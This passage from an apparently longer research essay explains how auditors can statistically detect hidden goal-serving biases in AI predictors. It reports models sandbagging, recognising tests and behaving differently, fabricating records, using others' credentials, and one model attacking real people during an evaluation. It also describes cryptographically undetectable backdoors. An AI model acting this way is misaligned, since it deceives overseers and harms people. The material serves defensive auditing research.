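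The chance that the money ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000 (Ville's inequality), no matter when or why the auditor stops. If 0.50 is correct instead, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.005 per contract on average, so the money reaches 1,000 after the same 1,400 outcomes as before.

The auditor can also skip any case, as long as the rule for skipping uses only information available when the forecast is made. Henzi and Ziegel used such a rule to compare rain forecasts only on days when at least one forecast would have led to a warning. An auditor could likewise bet only on supplier A's close calls. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values that test a forecaster's calibration directly.

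This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, an ordinary test with a fixed sample size generally detected a real difference more often. Power also depends on how well the auditor guesses the size of the bias. For small shifts, a bet that assumes half the true shift grows three quarters as fast as the best bet, while one that assumes twice the true shift doesn't grow at all. The auditor can instead estimate the shift from earlier outcomes and update the estimate as new ones arrive, which keeps the test valid. Late outcomes are harder to deal with, and contracts may take months to finish. In the simulations, e-values lost more power than an ordinary test as the delay grew.

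### When there are many suspects

Supplier A is only one possible beneficiary. An auditor who runs a separate test for each of 1,000 suppliers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm even if the predictor is sound. The auditor can instead divide the starting money equally among 1,000 bets, one per supplier. The bet on the favored supplier then has to grow 1,000 times as much to reach the same total, which takes another 6.9 nats. For a bias that adds 0.005 nats per case, the auditor would need 2,800 of that supplier's outcomes instead of 1,400.

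An auditor who expects several real biases can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The rule for doing so, as given in *A General Framework for Multiple Testing via E-value Aggregation and Data-Dependent Weighting* (2023), ranks n e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least n/(kα), and α is the chosen limit. With 1,000 suppliers and a limit of 5 percent, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 20,000, but ten findings need only 2,000 each. Wang and Ramdas (2020) proved in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that the limit holds however the tests depend on each other. This is useful here because the suppliers compete for the same contracts, so their tests aren't independent.

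The evidence required grows slowly enough with the number of goals tested that data would allow a very wide search. A 100-bit description can specify any of 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals. Testing them all would add 69 nats to the evidence required, for a total of about 15,000 outcomes at 0.005 nats each. But no computer could run 2¹⁰⁰ tests, so an auditor searching for a goal that nobody has thought of is likely to run out of computing power long before running out of outcomes.

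### Skewed data, caution or a goal

A consistent error in supplier A's favour counts as goal-serving even if it comes from records that make A look better than it is. The cause still matters, because correcting the records would fix a bias that came from them, but a predictor that aims to help A might find another way to do so.

More outcomes cannot show whether skewed records or a learned goal caused the shortfall in A's contracts if both would produce the same shortfall. An auditor who initially considers skewed records 1,000 times as likely should still consider them 1,000 times as likely after a million late contracts. Only observations that are more probable under one cause than the other can change that ratio.

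Directional errors with no apparent beneficiary are common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the probability of "yes" on average, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. If the questions are independent, even the smallest of these biases is about four standard errors from zero. The models' errors were also strongly correlated, but this is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. The models shared the outcomes, so their errors would be correlated even if their deviations were unrelated.

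Spiro suspects that the models learned the pattern from people. Across five subject areas, human forecasts on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release had biases much like the models', although five areas are too few to be sure. Other models lean towards "no". In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o got 19 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and 77 percent after the researchers altered them. A model that mostly answers "no" regardless of content would produce those scores.

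Changing the question while keeping the facts the same gives better evidence about causes. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models how likely something was to succeed and, separately, how likely it was to fail. They add the two percentages, subtract 100 and call a positive result optimism. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores. But a model that gives success 70 percent and failure 30 percent scores zero even if 70 percent is far too high, while one that gives each 60 percent scores +20. The measure therefore seems to capture a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names, which could also explain the lean towards "yes" that Spiro found.

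Their controlled comparisons are useful whatever the score measures. When the question stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared, so the bias arises when a model has to estimate the rate. Changing the subject from "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved scores by less than 2 points in the two models they tested this way, which counts against flattery as the cause. In their comparisons of base models with the chat versions developed from them, post-training lowered the score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family. Post-training can therefore set the direction of a bias, though these comparisons don't show which part of post-training has this effect.

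For supplier A, the most informative comparison would change who benefits. The auditor could describe the same factory, staff and record, but say that supplier B now owns the factory and keeps the profit. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, an honest predictor's answers depend on its data and prior, not on how desirable the consequences are. Its answer should therefore stay the same unless the change of owner would affect punctuality. The table gives the results to expect from three possible causes.

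| Change to the question or training | Flattering records about the factory | General optimism | A goal of helping supplier A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier B now owns the factory | Bias stays | Bias stays | Bias disappears or reverses |
| A different factory with a typical record, also owned by A | Bias disappears | Bias stays | Bias stays |
| The department signs above 0.6 instead of 0.5 | Bias stays where it was | Bias stays where it was | Bias moves to cases just below 0.6 |
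| Developers retrain on corrected records | Bias disappears | Bias stays | Bias may stay |

The same approach can distinguish a goal from caution in the safety variant. A cautious predictor overestimates the harm from an action whoever proposes it. Caution is a poor explanation if a predictor overestimates harm only when the action would help supplier A's competitors.

The first three comparisons need no outcomes, because the auditor only compares the predictor's answers with each other. Wording will change some answers, but if those changes are 0.05 up or down at random, the auditor can measure the average difference to within about 0.0007 using 5,000 pairs of questions.

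Even a clear reversal would need checking, because Cao and colleagues found that one sentence about an estimate's purpose shifted a model's scores, with no sign that the model had a goal of its own. An auditor should also try versions in which an unrelated company buys the factory. If the answers fall only when the profit goes to A's rival, they depend on who benefits, and flattering records about the factory no longer explain the bias. If the answers don't change, that is weaker evidence that the predictor is unbiased, since a predictor that recognised the altered questions as a test could answer them accurately.

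## Finding a bias that is rare or never scored

Suppose a predictor misreports a risk on one query in a million. The chance that a random sample of n queries contains no misreport is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/1,000,000). This falls to 5 percent when n is 1,000,000 × ln 20. An auditor therefore needs about three million queries, or three years of questions in the purchasing example, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a misreport at least once.

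The auditor also has to notice the bias. Suppose the predictor reports a 20 percent risk as 0.9 percent in one query in a million. An auditor who could recognise the affected cases would still need about 15 outcomes, and therefore 15 million queries, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the reported figure. An auditor who can't recognise them has to pool them with accurate answers of 0.9 percent. If one query in ten gets such an answer, the misreported cases raise the rate of harm in that group by about two in a million, and detecting this at three standard errors takes around 220 billion queries.

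A hidden trigger can be far rarer. If the predictor misreports only when a query contains one particular 20-letter string, a random 20-letter string has about one chance in 2 × 10²⁸ of matching it.

Narrowing the search helps more than enlarging the sample. If all the misreports fall in a category that makes up one in 1,000 queries, and the auditor knows which category, 3,000 queries from it are enough to find one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a more active search, in which AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour in a model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), such agents found models that used other people's credentials and fabricated records. Violations like these are easy to recognise, but a wrong probability is hard to recognise unless the auditor has something to compare it with. Unscored queries provide no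 outcome for comparison, so group calibration tests don't work on them either.

### Comparing related answers

Answers to related questions have to fit together whatever happens, so an auditor can check them immediately. If a predictor gives a supplier a 0.52 chance of finishing on time and, in a separate query, a 0.52 chance of finishing late, at least one answer is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into tests. They treat the answers as betting prices and measure the profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting the contradiction. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability r, the profit is

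−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)).

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.01, which is the threshold for failing the test. The supplier's two answers of 0.52 give only 0.0016 and pass. Near even odds, the profit is roughly the square of the discrepancy, so this measure, like a proper score, changes very little when discrepancies are small. An auditor looking for a consistent lean should average the discrepancies with their signs, as Cho and Koshiyama did in their optimism tests.

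Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters based on eight language models. The more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were of little use for predicting the scores.

Consistency checks are especially useful for rare errors because a program can run them on every query as it arrives. Suppose an action has a 40 percent chance of deleting a company's backups, deletion would cause the specified harm half the time, and the action is otherwise harmless. The total risk is then 20 percent. With three extra queries, the program can get the predictor's figures for the parts and compare them with its figure for the total. If the predictor gives these same figures for the parts but 0.9 percent for the total, the program can block the action the first time this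 happens.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether language models' probabilities satisfy the rule behind this example, the law of total probability. Two frontier models' answers satisfied it to within about 2 percentage points on average, while other models had inconsistencies that persisted when the wording changed. Within every model, answers that broke the rule badly had two to five times the error of coherent ones. The models differed in whether the direct answer or the one computed from the parts was more trustworthy. A safety check can avoid that choice by using whichever answer gives the higher risk.

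Removing contradictions does not necessarily remove errors. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them consistent, it improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks or in accuracy. A newer method, described in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), improved both consistency and accuracy by examining the reasoning behind related forecasts to reconcile them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training made models more coherent, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most of its models reliable on mutually exclusive and nested events. As coherence improves, fewer biases will show up as contradictions.

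A coherent bias passes all ten checks. For example, a predictor could answer as though it had read one extra report about supplier A, of a kind that is 1.2 times as likely to appear if A will finish on time as if A will be late. This would raise the predicted chance that A finishes on time from 0.48 to 0.53, and the department would sign. The predictor's answers would still obey every law of probability, because it would update all of them on the same imaginary report. Bengio and colleagues' training objective penalises breaking rules of paraphrase, entailment and contradiction. They expect that a predictor steering towards harm would usually break these rules, but this one would follow them all.

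But coherence forces the bias to spread to related predictions, which gives auditors another chance to detect it with outcome tests. Suppose A's factory has a 60 percent chance of having a full staff, and A finishes on time 70 percent of the time with a full staff and 15 percent of the time without one. The imaginary report then also raises the predicted chance of a full staff from 0.60 to 0.62. An auditor can count staff whether or not the department signed a contract, and about 3,700 such cases would reveal the shift at three standard errors. A coherent bias is hardest to detect when none of the questions it affects are scored.

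### Comparing separately trained predictors

A second predictor can expose a coherent bias even when no outcomes are observed, unless it shares that bias. In the table, each predictor has a 1 percent chance of understating a given serious risk. The columns differ in how much of that chance comes from a shared cause, and the entries give the chance that every predictor understates the risk, so that none raises an alarm.

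| Number of predictors | No common cause | A tenth from a common cause | Half from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 199 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

Adding predictors beyond the second helps almost not at all unless they differ in whatever causes the shared errors. Real models seem to have both shared and separate errors. The three models in Spiro's study all overestimated "yes", so comparing them would have missed much of that bias. The inconsistencies in *Latent Coherence* had no common direction across models, which suggests that they came from each model's own training and that comparing models should catch them more easily.

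When predictors disagree about a risk, the safety check needs a rule for combining their answers. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging their risk estimates can lead the check to approve a harmful action if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. The highest estimate on the committee can't be lower than that member's, but relying on it would let any far-fetched theory block every action.

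Their rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, selects the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of the risk. For example, a theory with a posterior probability of 0.97 might put the risk at 0.1 percent, and one with 0.03 might put it at 20 percent. The weighted average risk is about 0.7 percent, which is below a 1 percent threshold and would allow the action. The products are 0.00097 and 0.006, so the rule selects the second theory and blocks the action.

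The paper proves that with enough independent observations from a fixed source, the selected theory's estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof requires the true theory to have some prior weight, and it doesn't give the number of observations needed. Before that point the rule can fail. If the 20 percent theory is true but its posterior probability is still 0.001, the rule selects the other theory and approves the action.

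A developer could imitate the rule by taking the highest estimate from several trained predictors. The theorem wouldn't apply, because all of the predictors might be wrong about the risk. This version also lets any single predictor block an action. If one of them overstated harm only when an action would help supplier A's competitors, it could favour A just by blocking those actions.

### Searching a loss band

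Repeated training runs can also provide evidence about the training procedure itself. The theorem in the Scientist AI paper gives a useful bound only if dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band, that is, if R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues outline a test that could refute the assumption that they are rare.

1. Initialise many networks at random, train many others independently, and record the loss of each.
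2. Group the networks with nearly equal loss, and concentrate on the bands where training usually ends up.
3. Search each group for dangerous predictors, for instance with adversarial queries.
4. If many turn up in a band, reject the claim that they are rare there.

They suggest sampling more of each band with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent so it can keep moving among low-loss networks.

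The test can refute rarity much more easily than confirm it. If one in a million predictors in a band is dangerous, the chance of finding five or more in 1,000 random draws is about 10⁻¹⁷, so finding that many would refute the one-in-a-million estimate. Finding none in 1,000 draws rules out only shares above 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a share below one in a million would take three million draws with no dangerous predictors, and no feasible sample could support the share of 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ from the idealised sphere. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that certification would also need structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling.

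Even a refutation depends on how the dangerous predictors were found. A determined search can find or build one even if they are very rare, so a single example is weak evidence of how common they are. The search may also miss some. If it recognises only half of the dangerous predictors it examines, finding none in 1,000 networks rules out only shares above 0.6 percent.

A second proposal tests for enrichment by checking whether, within a loss band, features that training responds to, such as gradients and curvature, predict which networks belong to a stand-in dangerous set. The set might be networks that understate risks on some chosen group of queries. If one of these features is a strong predictor, training could favour dangerous networks through it, and K_B(t) may be large. If none is, that supports the claim that enrichment is small, but only for the stand-in set. The stand-in has to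 be common enough to study, and a much rarer dangerous set might correlate differently with the features.

Bengio and colleagues report no results from either test and list falsification protocols for specific harms as future work. D'Amour and colleagues set a small-scale precedent for the first test by training 100 versions of BERT, although the bias they examined, reliance on gender in sentence ratings, is not a dangerous set in the theorem's sense.

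### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well auditors recognise a hidden aim by training a model to have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during post-training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

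| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Queries only | 1 | 0 |

Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The task was also easier than finding an accidental bias, because the training data included documents describing the supposed flaws, which gave auditors who could search the data something definite to find. The objective also affected many ordinary answers, while a bias on one query in a million would almost never show up in a normal conversation.

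Auditors were less successful in a later game, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A sandbagging model deliberately performs below its ability, and the auditors could not reliably distinguish such models from the others. Sandbagging resembles selective bias more closely than the objective planted by Marks and colleagues does, because a sandbagging model behaves normally except on particular tasks.

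Both games used language models that researchers had deliberately altered. The success rates in these games depend on the kind of alteration, so we can't assume the same chance of finding a bias that arose by itself in a forecasting system.

### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a deliberate attacker can plant a backdoor that better auditing can't detect. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's answer when the input contains a secret trigger.

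Their first construction adds a small program to an ordinary classifier. The program treats one part of each input as a message and another as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for that message. If the signature is valid, the program changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

An auditor with black-box access can only submit queries and see the answers. This auditor would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. No efficient method can do that if secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers routinely assume but nobody has proved. An auditor with white-box access, who can read the weights and code, might notice the program that checks signatures.

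The second construction also stays hidden from someone with white-box access, but it covers a narrower class of models, those whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, which hides a secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting the difference is as hard as continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is intractable because it is linked to hard lattice problems. Another version, for simple networks with one hidden layer, relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data. Neither proof covers large language models. The attacker also can't use this method if developers generate the random numbers themselves.

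An accidental bias should be easier to find than a planted backdoor. An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by chance and present it later. Nobody has a secret trigger for an accidental bias, so it can do harm only on queries that come up in ordinary use, and auditors can sample those. There is also no evident reason gradient descent would produce a working signature checker, since one would not reduce the training loss. A learned goal could be harder to find than other accidental biases, but easier than a planted backdoor, if its rule depended on something auditors find hard to fake, such as convincing news from after training.

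Blocking a backdoor may be easier than detecting it. If a program rewords every question before the predictor receives it, a trigger that relies on exact wording will often fail. This protects against secret strings but not against a bias that depends on the question's meaning, for example on which supplier would benefit.

### When a model recognises the test

Auditors who question a model usually assume that it responds to test questions as it would to real ones, but this assumption is becoming less reliable for language models. In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated,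 according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. But suppose a predictor misreports one query in a million in ordinary use and answers accurately whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects a test on 96 percent of test queries, an auditor needs 75 million queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a misreport, instead of the three million needed if it never suspected one. An accurate answer in a test is weak evidence even on a query that would certainly produce a misreport in ordinary use. An unbiased predictor would always answer that query accurately and this one would do so 96 percent of the time, so an accurate answer multiplies the odds that the predictor is unbiased by only 1.04.

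OpenAI researchers found the opposite distortion when they compared six models' behaviour in a safety test about respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. Infobae reports that the models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and in 5 to 24 percent of real sessions.

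The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the gap. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests only approximately matched the real sessions. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help to rank models even though it did not accurately predict how often they would misbehave.

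For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for test awareness inside the model as well as in its text. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the result. In 43 percent of transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed behaviour. Without that estimate, auditors can't correct their results for the effect.

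Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Two other Claude models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI could not rule out that they had recognised the evaluation.

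Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, partly because newer models detect inconsistencies in simulated tools. These findings all concern assistants and agents, but a predictor that receives a single question has fewer such clues.

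Auditors of a predictor can also avoid separate tests. The departments can send their real questions, and the auditor can pick a random share of them for closer checking after the predictor has answered. Nothing in a question could then reveal whether the auditor will pick it. This works for comparisons with outcomes or with a second predictor. Consistency checks are harder to disguise because they need follow-up questions, and several closely related questions about the same contract could look like a test.
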